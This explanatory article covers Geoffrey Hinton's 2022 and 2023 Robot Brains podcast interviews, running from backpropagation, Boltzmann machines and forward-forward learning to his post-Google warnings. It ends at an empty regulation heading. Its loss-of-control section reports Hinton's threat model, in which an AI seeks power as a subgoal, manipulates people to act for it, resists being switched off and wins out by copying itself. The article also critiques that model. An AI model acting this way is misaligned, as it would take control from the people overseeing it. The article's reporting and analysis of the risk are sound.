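# Geoffrey Hinton's interviews on The Robot Brains podcast, 2022 and 2023

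## What are the Robot Brains interviews, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Robot Brains interviews are two long conversations between Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, and Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who hosts The Robot Brains Podcast. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of the connections. Hinton appeared on the podcast in June 2022, while he worked at Google, and again in May 2023, days after his resignation became public. The first conversation was mostly about how brains and machines learn, and the second was about the dangers of AI.

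### Hinton

Hinton was born in London in 1947. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and spent a year as an apprentice carpenter before he went to Edinburgh in 1972 as a graduate student in AI. Most of the field then favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules into a system, but Hinton wanted networks that would learn for themselves. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks and given them up, and in an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024) Hinton remembered many of their meetings as shouting matches. He kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he could not make the networks work within six months, but each time he needed another six months.

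Hinton made his name with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", written with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. A neural network's weights are numbers that give the strength of its connections. The paper described backpropagation, a method that uses the error at the network's output to work out how each weight should change. Experiments in the paper showed that networks trained this way could form useful internal representations of their data. The paper made the method popular, but Seppo Linnainmaa had proposed the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had suggested applying it to neural networks in 1974. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that Hinton and others give such predecessors too little credit. Hinton said in 2018 that the basic idea had been Rumelhart's.

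Hinton admits that for years afterwards the networks did not work very well. They first improved on existing methods in speech recognition. In 2009 two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, got slightly better results from a neural network than from the established technology, and by 2012 Google had put the method into Android phones. The next advance was in image recognition. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had started a yearly contest, the ImageNet Challenge, in which programs trained on millions of sorted pictures had to classify new ones. In 2012 two more of Hinton's doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered AlexNet, a neural network they had developed with him. It did "much better than the existing technology", Hinton said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Many researchers who had ignored neural networks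 for decades then began using them.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a small company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013 for $44 million. Hinton worked half time at Google for ten years, until the end of April 2023, alongside his university research in Toronto.

Hinton's honours came late in his career. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The hosts of Theory & Practice (2022), a podcast from the investment firm GV, said the award was for breakthroughs that made neural networks a critical component of computing. In 2024, after both conversations with Abbeel, Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls that his first thought when the call came was that he did not do physics and that it might be a prank. The prize announcement highlighted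 the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network whose units switch on and off partly at random. Hinton had told his Edinburgh interviewers four months earlier that the Boltzmann machine was a great idea "that never worked that well".

### Abbeel

Abbeel is thirty years younger than Hinton. He grew up near Antwerp and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2008 on getting robots to learn from demonstrations and by trial and error. At Berkeley he directs the Robot Learning Lab and co-directs the university's AI research lab. His biography in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) lists three companies he founded: Gradescope, which helps teachers grade homework and exams; Berkeley Open Arms, which makes low-cost robot arms; and Covariant, which he and three of his students set up in 2017 to automate work in warehouses and factories. Covariant was still his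 company during both interviews. Amazon hired its founders in August 2024.

Abbeel was Andrew Ng's first PhD student at Stanford, not a student of Hinton's, as some accounts claim. His academic connection to Hinton is more distant. Ng studied under Michael Jordan, who studied under David Rumelhart, Hinton's co-author in 1986. Abbeel therefore met Hinton as a fellow researcher, and his own robots depend on the kind of learning Hinton had spent his career defending.

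According to its own description, The Robot Brains Podcast features people "attempting to build robots with brains", but its guests are more varied than that. In 2022 and 2023 they included Bengio, the founders of several start-ups, an astronaut aboard the International Space Station, and John Schulman of OpenAI, a former doctoral student of Abbeel's.

### The three episodes

Abbeel's team made three episodes from two conversations. Listeners had sent in so many questions over Twitter that the team split the first conversation and gave the questions their own episode.

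The Robot Brains Podcast's *Geoff Hinton on revolutionizing artificial intelligence... again* (2022) came out on 1 June and lasts 83 minutes. Its announced subjects are the differences between the brain and existing neural networks trained by backpropagation, what sleep is for, and the case for growing computers instead of building them in factories. The timed list of fifteen chapters published with the video shows a short introduction followed by about 27 minutes on brains and learning. One chapter in that part is about why learning needs unsupervised local objective functions, which are goals that one part of a network can pursue using nearby information and unlabeled data, without an error signal from the network's output. Two others are about spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do.

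The middle of the episode, about 25 minutes, covers Hinton's biography, including AlexNet, the move to Google, the "secret auction" of his company at a research conference, and his beginnings in psychology and carpentry. The conversation then returns to ideas, starting with the longest chapter, a little over twelve minutes on growing computers. The next topics are sleep and Boltzmann machines, the need for "negative data", and t-SNE, a technique for drawing complicated data as a flat map, which Hinton developed with Laurens van der Maaten in 2008. No chapter title mentions danger or safety.

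The second episode, *Twitter Q&A with Geoff Hinton*, came out on 8 June 2022 and lasts 43 minutes. Its published description lists eight questions. The first is whether Hinton is concerned about AI becoming too successful, so the subject of risk came up nearly a year before he left Google, though the description doesn't include his answer. Others are about how conscious today's neural networks are, how much a body matters for intelligence, how the brain works, what comes next in AI and what PhD students should work on. The two personal questions are about childhood experiences and about mania and genius.

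The Robot Brains Podcast released *Geoff Hinton Returns*, a 57-minute episode, on 10 May 2023. This time the full title calls Hinton "the Godfather of AI" and says that he quit Google to warn of AI risks. The two-sentence description lists four subjects: whether AI is smarter than people, the role of regulation, the fusing of human and artificial intelligence, and Hinton's next steps. It doesn't mention sleep, spikes or growing computers, but the episode may still have covered them.

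Readers who want to check Hinton's exact words need the audio or the podcast app Metacast, which advertises in-app transcripts for every episode. Metacast's web pages for the episodes of 1 June 2022 and 10 May 2023 carry only descriptions, and the podcast's own pages for the two 2022 episodes have no transcripts. Descriptions and chapter titles are good evidence of what the two men discussed, but not of what Hinton concluded. His papers and the dated interviews he gave elsewhere are safer printed sources for his conclusions.

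### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

In much of the 2022 conversation, the speakers assume that the listener knows how a neural network learns. The units of a network usually sit in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes a number on. Hinton has explained this to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on the science programme StarTalk, which uses the example of recognising a bird: units in the first layer might detect an edge, units in the second a beak, and units in the third a bird's head. The network learns to detect features such as the beak by adjusting its weights, without anyone programming them in.

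Several layers matter because one layer of adjustable weights can do surprisingly little. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such a network cannot even tell whether two on-off inputs differ. Suppose a unit turns on when the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It must turn on when only one input is on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. A middle layer solves the problem. One middle unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on only when the first is on and the second is off.

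Hinton's fellow students in Edinburgh took Minsky and Papert's 1969 result as proof that neural networks were nonsense. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that the two had not proved this about deeper networks, which nobody yet knew how to train. He believes they had in mind a procedure guaranteed to find the right weights, and nobody ever found one. Backpropagation doesn't guarantee the right weights, but it finds what Hinton calls "pretty good solutions", and these turned out to be enough in practice.

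The smallest network that shows the method is a chain of one input, one middle unit and one output. If the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 0.4, the middle unit has the value 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the correct answer, called the target, is 1, the output is 0.8 too low.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is, which researchers call the loss. A common choice is half the squared error, here ½ × (0.2 − 1)² = 0.32. For each weight, the method has to find the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as that weight goes up. Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the input:

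1. With this loss, the gradient at the output is the output minus the target: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.
2. The second weight multiplies the middle unit's value of 0.5, so its gradient is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.
3. To reach the middle unit, the error signal passes back through the second weight: −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32.
4. The first weight multiplies the input, which is 1, so its gradient is −0.32 × 1 = −0.32.

(The loss is also 0.32, but only by coincidence.) Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. The network now moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.532 and the second from 0.4 to 0.44. The new output is 0.532 × 0.44, or about 0.234, and the loss falls from 0.32 to about 0.293. A second round raises the output to about 0.272, and further rounds move it closer to 1.

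One could also estimate the gradients by changing one weight slightly, running the network again and measuring the change in the loss. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss by about 0.0032, which agrees with a gradient of −0.32. This is easy with two weights, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs for each correction. Backpropagation gets every gradient from a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Real networks also apply a further step at each middle unit, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without it, a chain of multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, so a weight of 0.5 followed by one of 0.4 would have the same effect as a single weight of 0.2. The further step adds one multiplication at each middle unit to the backward pass, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

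The third step of the calculation matters most for the 2022 conversation. The correction to the first weight depends on the second weight, which belongs to a connection further along the chain. If the second weight were 0, the first would get no correction, however large the error. If it were −0.4, the output would be −0.2, the error signal −1.2 and the gradient for the first weight +0.48, so the first weight would have to go down instead of up. A computer can look up the second weight because it stores every weight. In the brain, there is no obvious way for information about the strength of a later connection between nerve cells to reach an earlier one, which is one reason Hinton and others doubt that the brain learns by backpropagation.

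## What did Hinton say in 2022 about how brains and machines learn?

By 2022 Hinton had come to think that the brain probably does not learn by backpropagation, the method he had helped popularize. He had made this argument in other interviews in the months before his conversation with Abbeel. In Theory and Practice's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (April 2022), he said that the problem of how a big network of neurons learns had basically been solved by stochastic gradient descent, which nudges every weight in whichever direction reduces the error on a few examples. Backpropagation is one way to find those directions, and Hinton's doubt was specifically about whether the brain uses it.

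### Why the brain probably does not use backpropagation

The problem with later weights comes from how nerve cells connect. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, mostly carries signals in one direction, so to send errors backwards the brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths matched the first. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened this objection by showing that a network can learn quite well when the backward connections have fixed, random strengths, because the forward weights gradually align with them.

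Errors can also be positive or negative, but a nerve cell cannot fire a negative number of times. Hinton proposed that the brain could represent an error by the rate at which a cell's activity changes, as he told the journalist Craig Smith in Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI*. The error signal would be positive if feedback pushed a cell from 20 pulses a second up to 25, and negative if it pushed the cell down to 15. Hinton thought the brain could do backpropagation this way "if it wanted to", but he found the scheme clumsy.

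Timing is a harder problem because the visual system works like an assembly line, with earlier areas moving on to the next image while later areas deal with the previous one. Suppose the third layer of a network is working on frame 8 of a video while the first layer is already on frame 10. A backward pass for frame 8 needs the first layer's activity from frame 8, so the network has to store that activity or stop taking in new frames. Engineers train many video networks by backpropagation through time, which works back through a whole sequence of frames. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton told the psychologist Stephen José Hanson that there was "no way in hell" the brain did that.

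Hanson was not persuaded and suggested that a slower, parallel system, perhaps in the cerebellum, could work out the corrections and deliver them late. He added that Hinton's argument came close to proof by lack of imagination. Hinton agreed, and said his favourite example of this fault was Noam Chomsky, who saw no good way for children to learn language and so thought they could not.

Hinton had what he called "a pretty good reason" for his doubt, which was that the brain has far more synapses than experiences to learn from. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and he guessed that 10 trillion of them serve vision. In a lifetime a person makes about 10 billion fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, which leaves at least a thousand synapses for each fixation. Artificial networks usually have far fewer weights relative to their data, and backpropagation is very good at packing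 knowledge into them. A few billion weights are enough to translate moderately well between 50 languages. Hinton and Hanson worked out that a single voxel, the smallest block in a brain scan, holds about that many synapses, and Hinton did not believe that a brain could fit 50 languages into one voxel. He concluded that evolution had optimised the brain to learn as much as possible from each experience, rather than to pack knowledge into few synapses, because synapses are easy to maintain and collecting data "involves possibly getting killed".

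This is why he told Smith that backpropagation was "too good an algorithm for the brain". But backpropagation still worked when he trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with about the brain's ratio of weights to examples, or roughly half a billion weights for 60,000 images. He attributed this to the network quickly reaching zero errors on its training data, after which it stopped learning. Since backpropagation does not fail with many weights and little data, Hinton's claim has to be that some other method would learn more from the same data, and in 2022 he had no such method to show.

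Hinton told Hanson that a body that can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth could surely grow something that does backpropagation. But he doubted that the brain actually does it, saying, "I'm beginning to think it's probably not."

### Goals close at hand

With local objective functions, the brain would not have to send errors back from a network's output. Hinton wanted these objectives to be unsupervised because he thinks most human learning is. He told Smith that a child learns to tell cows from sheep by looking at them, and its mother only supplies the names. He said rewards and punishments carry too little information for this kind of learning, and that nobody learns to see "by stubbing your toe all the time".

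One simple local goal is to reconstruct the input. An autoencoder is a network that does this by turning its input into an internal code and then rebuilding the input from the code. An engineer can train one layer to encode an image, fix its weights, then train a second layer to encode the first layer's activity, and so on. No error has to pass through the whole stack. Hinton used a method of this kind in 2006 to get deep networks working.

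Another possible goal is agreement, where a network learns to give similar codes to two crops of the same photograph. This goal is useless on its own, because the network can satisfy it perfectly by giving every crop the same code, so the codes must also differ when the crops come from different photographs. Researchers call this contrastive learning, and Hinton had worked on it with Sue Becker in the early 1990s.

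Hinton tried to base a theory of the brain on agreement. In a method he named back relaxation, each layer's activity should match what the layer above predicts from the same image and differ from what it predicts from other images. Information from the top moves down only one layer each time the network processes an image, so the network has to process the same image repeatedly. The method seemed to do well at first. Hinton called it "a huge disappointment" when he ran better controls and found that his layer-by-layer training from 2006 did just as well without any top-down predictions.

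One chapter of the 2022 episode is titled "Mass auto-encoders", almost certainly a mishearing of "masked autoencoders", which Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook had introduced in November 2021. Their program cuts an image into 196 patches, hides three quarters of them, and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels from the 49 that remain. The images need no labels, and the network has to learn what objects look like to fill the gaps well. But the error appears only at the output, and backpropagation carries it back through every layer. Masked autoencoders therefore meet half of Hinton's requirement, because their goal is unsupervised but not local. He had proposed something similar in a 2021 paper on GLOM, an imagined vision system that would learn by filling in missing regions and by encouraging its parts to agree with one another.

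A general weakness of local goals is that they give a network's first layer no information about which details will matter later. A layer that learns only to reconstruct a photograph may use its capacity on the texture of the grass and lose the whiskers that show the animal is a cat. Backpropagation avoids this because it uses the final error to adjust every layer.

### Spikes

Most artificial units output ordinary numbers such as 0.37, whereas a nerve cell sends pulses, or spikes, that all look much alike. In a simple model of a spiking neuron, incoming spikes raise the cell's voltage, which leaks away between them. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires and resets.

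Counting spikes is one way to read a number from them, but it is slow. Telling a cell that fires 50 times a second from one that fires 60 times takes about a tenth of a second, enough for five spikes from one and six from the other. The exact time of a single spike can convey a number much sooner. In *Spiking Boltzmann Machines* (1999), Hinton and Brown showed how precise spike times could convey real-valued quantities quickly and accurately.

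Spikes make backpropagation awkward because a small change to a weight usually leaves a neuron's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. Engineers get around this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during the backward pass.

Spike times may also help the brain learn. Neuroscientists have found that many synapses grow stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker when it fires just after. If the receiving cell's firing rate is rising, more of its spikes come after any given input spike than before it, so on balance the synapse strengthens. If the rate is falling, the synapse weakens. The synapse is in effect responding to the rate of change in the cell's firing, which Hinton had suggested as the brain's error signal. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that changes in firing rate represent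 errors.

### Sleep and negative data

The ideas about sleep and negative data that Hinton discussed with Abbeel date from the 1980s. At the time, he was so sure of the Boltzmann machine that he withdrew at the last minute as an author of an influential set of books on neural networks, because they were mainly about backpropagation. "That was a mistake", he said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*.

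The units of a Boltzmann machine are either on (1) or off (0). Visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and hidden units learn to represent patterns in it. Each connection has the same weight in both directions. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total x, and turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). A large positive total nearly always turns it on, a large negative total nearly always turns it off, and a total of zero gives it an even chance.

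The machine can also generate images. It starts with each unit randomly on or off, then updates one unit at a time until the overall statistics stop changing. The pattern on the visible units is then the image. In his Nobel lecture slides, Hinton (2024) calls this "letting the network dream".

Learning compares the data with the dreams:

change in weight = learning rate × (how often both units are on with real data − how often both are on in the network's own data)

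Suppose two connected units are on together 60% of the time when the visible units hold real images, and 45% of the time when the network runs freely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.015. If the two percentages were reversed, the weight would fall by the same amount. Learning stops once the two percentages match for every connected pair.

The second figure comes from negative data, which the network must learn to make less likely. Without it, the rule would strengthen every connection between units that were ever on together, and the weights would grow until almost every unit switched on at once, regardless of the training images.

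Hinton was excited by how little information is needed to adjust each weight. Suppose a row of units is joined by five weights, with a visible unit at each end, and the two end units should always take opposite values. An odd number of the weights must then be negative, so the right change to the first weight depends on the signs of the other four. This dependence is the difficulty with backpropagation in the brain. In a Boltzmann machine, the difference between the two figures already contains all the information about the other weights that is needed to adjust the first, and a synapse could measure that difference locally.

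The rule requires two periods, one for real data and one for data the network generates. Hinton and Terry Sejnowski, who invented the machine with him, saw a resemblance to waking and sleeping. In Paperspace's *Do Machines Dream?*, Sejnowski recalls that the pair were "completely convinced we had figured out how the brain works". But they had only the resemblance to go on, and nobody has shown that a sleeping brain subtracts what it dreams. Biologists have other explanations for sleep, such as the strengthening of recent memories.

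Boltzmann machines were also slow because they had to settle repeatedly before each change of weights. A simplified version, with no connections among the hidden units or among the visible ones, learns much faster. Hinton told Theory and Practice that in about 2005, stacks of these restricted Boltzmann machines, trained without backpropagation, did slightly better on MNIST than support vector machines, then the leading method.

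### Computers that grow

The episode also covered why, in the words of The Robot Brains Podcast, "it's better to grow our computers than manufacture them". Hinton had made this case two months earlier on the GV podcast. An ordinary computer keeps software separate from hardware, so if a machine breaks, its owner can load the same program or weights onto another one. Hinton calls such computers immortal, and thinks they are right for jobs like banking, where mistakes are costly. He expected a second kind to appear alongside them. His example was a toaster that can chat about bread, with a $2 chip that runs on a few watts and has abilities like those of the language model GPT-3.

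Much of the saving would come from analog hardware, which represents numbers by physical quantities. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a digital chip performs about 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit operations, and it must drive its transistors hard enough that each bit is reliably 0 or 1. An analog circuit can use a voltage for a unit's activity and a conductance, the ease with which current flows, for a weight. The current through each connection is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add, so the total current is the weighted sum of the activities.

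Such circuits are hard to make identical, and Hinton proposed to stop trying. He compared grown computers to plants in pots of the same shape, whose root balls have the same outline but whose roots run differently inside. Each computer would have to learn to use its own quirks. Backpropagation is poorly suited to such computers because it requires accurate knowledge of what each component does, which nobody would have.

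Hinton thought that hardware that keeps each weight at its connection would also remove an obstacle to using what he calls fast weights, which are quick, temporary changes in connection strength. The brain changes its synapses at many speeds, and he thought the quick changes could serve as short-term memory. Present-day chips take so long to fetch a weight from memory that they must use it on many examples at once, so the weight cannot vary with what the network has just seen.

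The drawback is that the weights one machine learns are useless in any other. If two machines are wired differently, a weight from one may have no matching connection in the other. "When it dies, it dies", Hinton said, so he called this mortal computation. An old machine can teach a younger one only by distillation, in which the younger machine learns to give the same answers as the old one. These answers are more informative than plain labels. For a badly written 2, the old machine might give 90% to "2" and 8% to "3", which shows the younger one that the two digits look alike. Even so, the younger machine learns only from the examples it sees, while a digital network can pass on everything it has learned at once by copying its weights. This advantage alarmed Hinton in 2023.

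### The forward-forward algorithm

Mortal computers need a learning method that works without backpropagation, and Hinton presented a candidate at the NeurIPS conference six months after his talk with Abbeel. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2022), he said that units don't have to pass back derivatives or remember their activities, and that the network can learn from a stream of sensory data without interrupting it. His paper on the method, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, followed in December.

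TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022) explains that the method replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, a positive one on real data and a negative one on negative data. Each layer has a score called its goodness, usually the sum of its units' squared activities. Learning raises the goodness above a threshold for real data and lowers it below that threshold for negative data.

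For example, if a layer has three units and a threshold of 3, a real image that produces activities of 1, 2 and 0 has a goodness of 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. Subtracting the threshold from the goodness and applying the same curve as in the Boltzmann machine gives the layer's probability that the data are real, which is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. If a negative image produces activities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the goodness is 1.5 and the probability is about 18%. Both probabilities favor the right answer, so the weights change only a little. Each change depends on the activity at both ends of the connection and on the layer's goodness, all of which are available locally.

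The network also has to scale each layer's activities to a standard overall size before passing them on. Otherwise, the second layer could reproduce the first layer's classification just from how large the activities were. Scaling removes the goodness but keeps the pattern of activity, so the next layer has to base its own classification on that.

For handwritten digits, Hinton wrote a label into the first ten pixels of each image, using the right label for positive examples and a wrong one for negative examples. To classify a new digit, the network tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest goodness. A network with four hidden layers got 1.36% of the test digits wrong after 60 passes through the training data. Comparable networks trained by backpropagation get about 1.4% wrong after about 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the best forward-forward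 error rate was 41%, against 37% for backpropagation. Hinton wrote that the method was somewhat slower, generalised a little less well on several test problems, and was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was not an issue.

Hinton also returned to his old idea about sleep, telling Radical Ventures, an investment firm, that a network could process its negative data offline, "or asleep". He hoped this brought him closer to understanding the brain, though he said "I may be the only person that thinks that". His evidence on sleep was poor. An early draft of the paper reported that a network could learn from a long run of real data followed by a long run of negative data, but Hinton could not repeat the result and came to suspect a bug. Long separate runs worked only with very cautious settings, which is a problem for the theory because people stay awake for sixteen hours at a stretch.

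Later researchers have improved the method, especially its negative data. In *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), Xing Chen and colleagues made positive examples by pairing an image with itself and negative ones by pairing it with a different image, so they didn't need labels. Their network classified about 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 59% for Hinton's, though it was a different kind of network. Good networks trained by backpropagation exceed 95%. Most of this work is aimed at small, low-power devices. At the end of 2026, developers still use backpropagation to train the leading AI models, which run on digital hardware that suits it.

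## What did Hinton warn of in May 2023, after leaving Google?

Hinton warned that AI systems might soon become more intelligent than people and take control from them. He said so in interviews and talks in the weeks after his resignation became public.

### The resignation

The *New York Times* reported Hinton's resignation on Monday 1 May 2023. According to Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Hinton had told Google in April that he was resigning. On the Thursday before the report, he talked by phone with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, dates the resignation to 31 March.

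Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton objected the same day in a tweet, which appears in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He said the report implied that he had left to criticise Google, when he had wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He added that "Google has acted very responsibly". Two days later he told a conference that the reporter had tried very hard to get him to express regret, and that in the end he had admitted to "slight regrets".

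In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton gave three reasons for leaving Google: he was 75 and found technical work harder, his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves. In 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. The Robot Brains episode's title, which says he quit to warn of AI risks, therefore gives only part of his explanation.

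### Is AI smarter than people?

The Robot Brains Podcast listed this first among the four subjects it announced for its 10 May episode. Hinton discussed most of the four with other interviewers that month, and those interviews make his position clear.

Hinton said AI was "not yet" smarter than people. He told the BBC on 2 May, as Fortune (2023) reported, that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, knew far more than any person but did not reason as well. It could do simple reasoning, though. Hinton had told it that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. It suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. He put its reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90, a loose comparison for a system with such uneven abilities. He told Lazarus that AI might overtake people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years".

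He expected this because digital networks seemed to him to learn better than brains. He gave the figures below in an interview with Bennett and Cuevas of PBS NewsHour on 5 May, in another interview in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), and in the conference talk, from which the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted excerpts.

| | Large language model | Human brain |
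|---|---|---|
| Connections | About 1 trillion | About 100 trillion |
| General knowledge | At least 1,000 times one person's | One person's |
| Power | About a megawatt in training | About 30 watts |
| Speed of sharing what it has learned | Trillions of bits a second | Hundreds of bits a second |

If a model has a hundredth of the brain's connections and knows 1,000 times as much, it stores 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Hinton concluded that backpropagation may be a much better learning method than the brain's, and called this "scary."

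The calculation relied on unconfirmed inputs, since OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4 and nobody had measured the factor of 1,000. The model was also trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would read about 3 billion words. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model, released in February 2023, on 1.4 trillion word fragments, or roughly a trillion words, which is more than 300 times as many. Much of the difference in knowledge could come from this difference in the amount of text. In 2022 Hinton had said that the brain's many connections help it learn as much as possible from few experiences. His figures are good evidence that backpropagation can store a lot of knowledge in relatively few connections, but they don't show that it learns more from each example.

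Hinton's other argument, about sharing, doesn't depend on these estimates. It describes how engineers already train large models:

1. Engineers put copies of the same network, with identical weights, on many machines.
2. Each copy processes different data and works out how it would change each weight.
3. The copies exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average.

Suppose three copies calculate changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01 for the same weight. The average is +0.01, and all three copies make that change. They remain identical, and each has learned from data that only the others saw. With 10,000 copies, Hinton's usual example, the model can learn from 10,000 times as much data in the same time. He compared a doctor who has seen 1,000 patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second would notice patterns in rare diseases that the first could never see.

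People cannot pool their learning this way because no two brains have the same wiring. The same obstacle means that what a system learns through mortal computation dies with its hardware. Hinton said that if he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, he could pass it on only through a "long painful process" of explanation. In a later version of the argument, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. At his figure of 300 bits a second for speech, a person would have to talk without a break for about 105 years to convey that much. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured a much lower average of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. At that rate, a trillion bits would take some 800 years.

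Bits are a crude measure here, because a trillion bits of weight changes may contain little new knowledge, while a short sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. Hinton's claim that when one copy learns something "all the others know it" also needs a qualification, because the copies pool what they learn only during training. The chatbots of 2023 did not change their weights as they talked, so a fact that one user told ChatGPT did not spread to everyone else's copy. Even so, people have no equivalent of this pooling.

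### From greater ability to loss of control

Hinton also explained why a very capable machine might try to take control. His explanation began with subgoals, the intermediate aims a system sets itself to reach a goal. A person who wants to get to the airport, for example, makes a subgoal of finding a taxi. Hinton thought people would inevitably let AI systems create subgoals because the systems work better that way. This was already beginning in 2023. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* mentions AutoGPT and BabyAGI, experimental projects that linked chatbots with other programs to string simple tasks together.

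Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. Hinton's example for Lazarus was a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up, and drops it again. The baby is learning to control his mother, which will help him get everything else he wants. A machine could likewise start with a reasonable goal from its owner and conclude that it should first get more power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves.

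Hinton warned that the machine would not need a body to get power, because it could persuade people to act for it. It would have learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He compared the people it manipulated to a two-year-old who is asked whether he wants peas or cauliflower and doesn't realise he could refuse both. He also said that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, an allusion to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

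Hinton also argued to Lazarus that if several superhuman systems existed and one began making copies of itself, evolution would favor the best at copying, which would crowd out the rest, and being kind to people might not help it win. When Lazarus asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous system, Hinton smiled and paraphrased HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses its crew's orders. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he said more bluntly that people have no chance of keeping control if the machines want it: "It will be hopeless." Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told the conference digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

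The weakest step in this argument is from power being useful to a machine seeking it. A program that books a taxi would gain almost nothing by taking over the airport, and trying would take far more effort than booking the taxi. A system has much more reason to seek power when its goal is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible, and its design doesn't limit the means it may use. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap, because for now companies decide which models to copy, and they have reason to choose obedient ones. Hinton's argument shows how people could lose control of AI, but not how likely that is.

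He was reluctant to put a number on it himself. When Lazarus pressed him, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, which was that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50%. The rule's answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the outcomes were extinction, loss of control without extinction, and continued human control, it would give each a third.

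### Misuse by people

Hinton distinguished the risk of an AI takeover from the harm people could do with AI. He told Bennett that AI could flood the world with fake news, deepen political divisions by feeding people whatever makes them indignant, and put people out of work while the profits go to the rich. He had worried for much longer about autonomous weapons, which he called "robot soldiers". According to Metz, he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon.

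The two kinds of risk are connected, because the people who build AI decide what goals it starts with. Hinton said that many of the organisations developing it are defence departments, which don't necessarily want its first rule to be that it should be nice to people. When the conference interviewer asked whether people would be safe if there were no bad actors, he replied, "I don't know", and said only that they would be safer.

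Bennett suggested to Hinton that talk of an AI takeover distracts from present harms such as fraud and discrimination. Hinton said he didn't want to distract from those, but that many other people were already discussing them. He also thought rival countries were most likely to cooperate on preventing a takeover, since none of them wants machines in charge. He saw no such shared interest in stopping fake news, because "some politicians would like to lose democracy", as he told PBS.

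### Regulation

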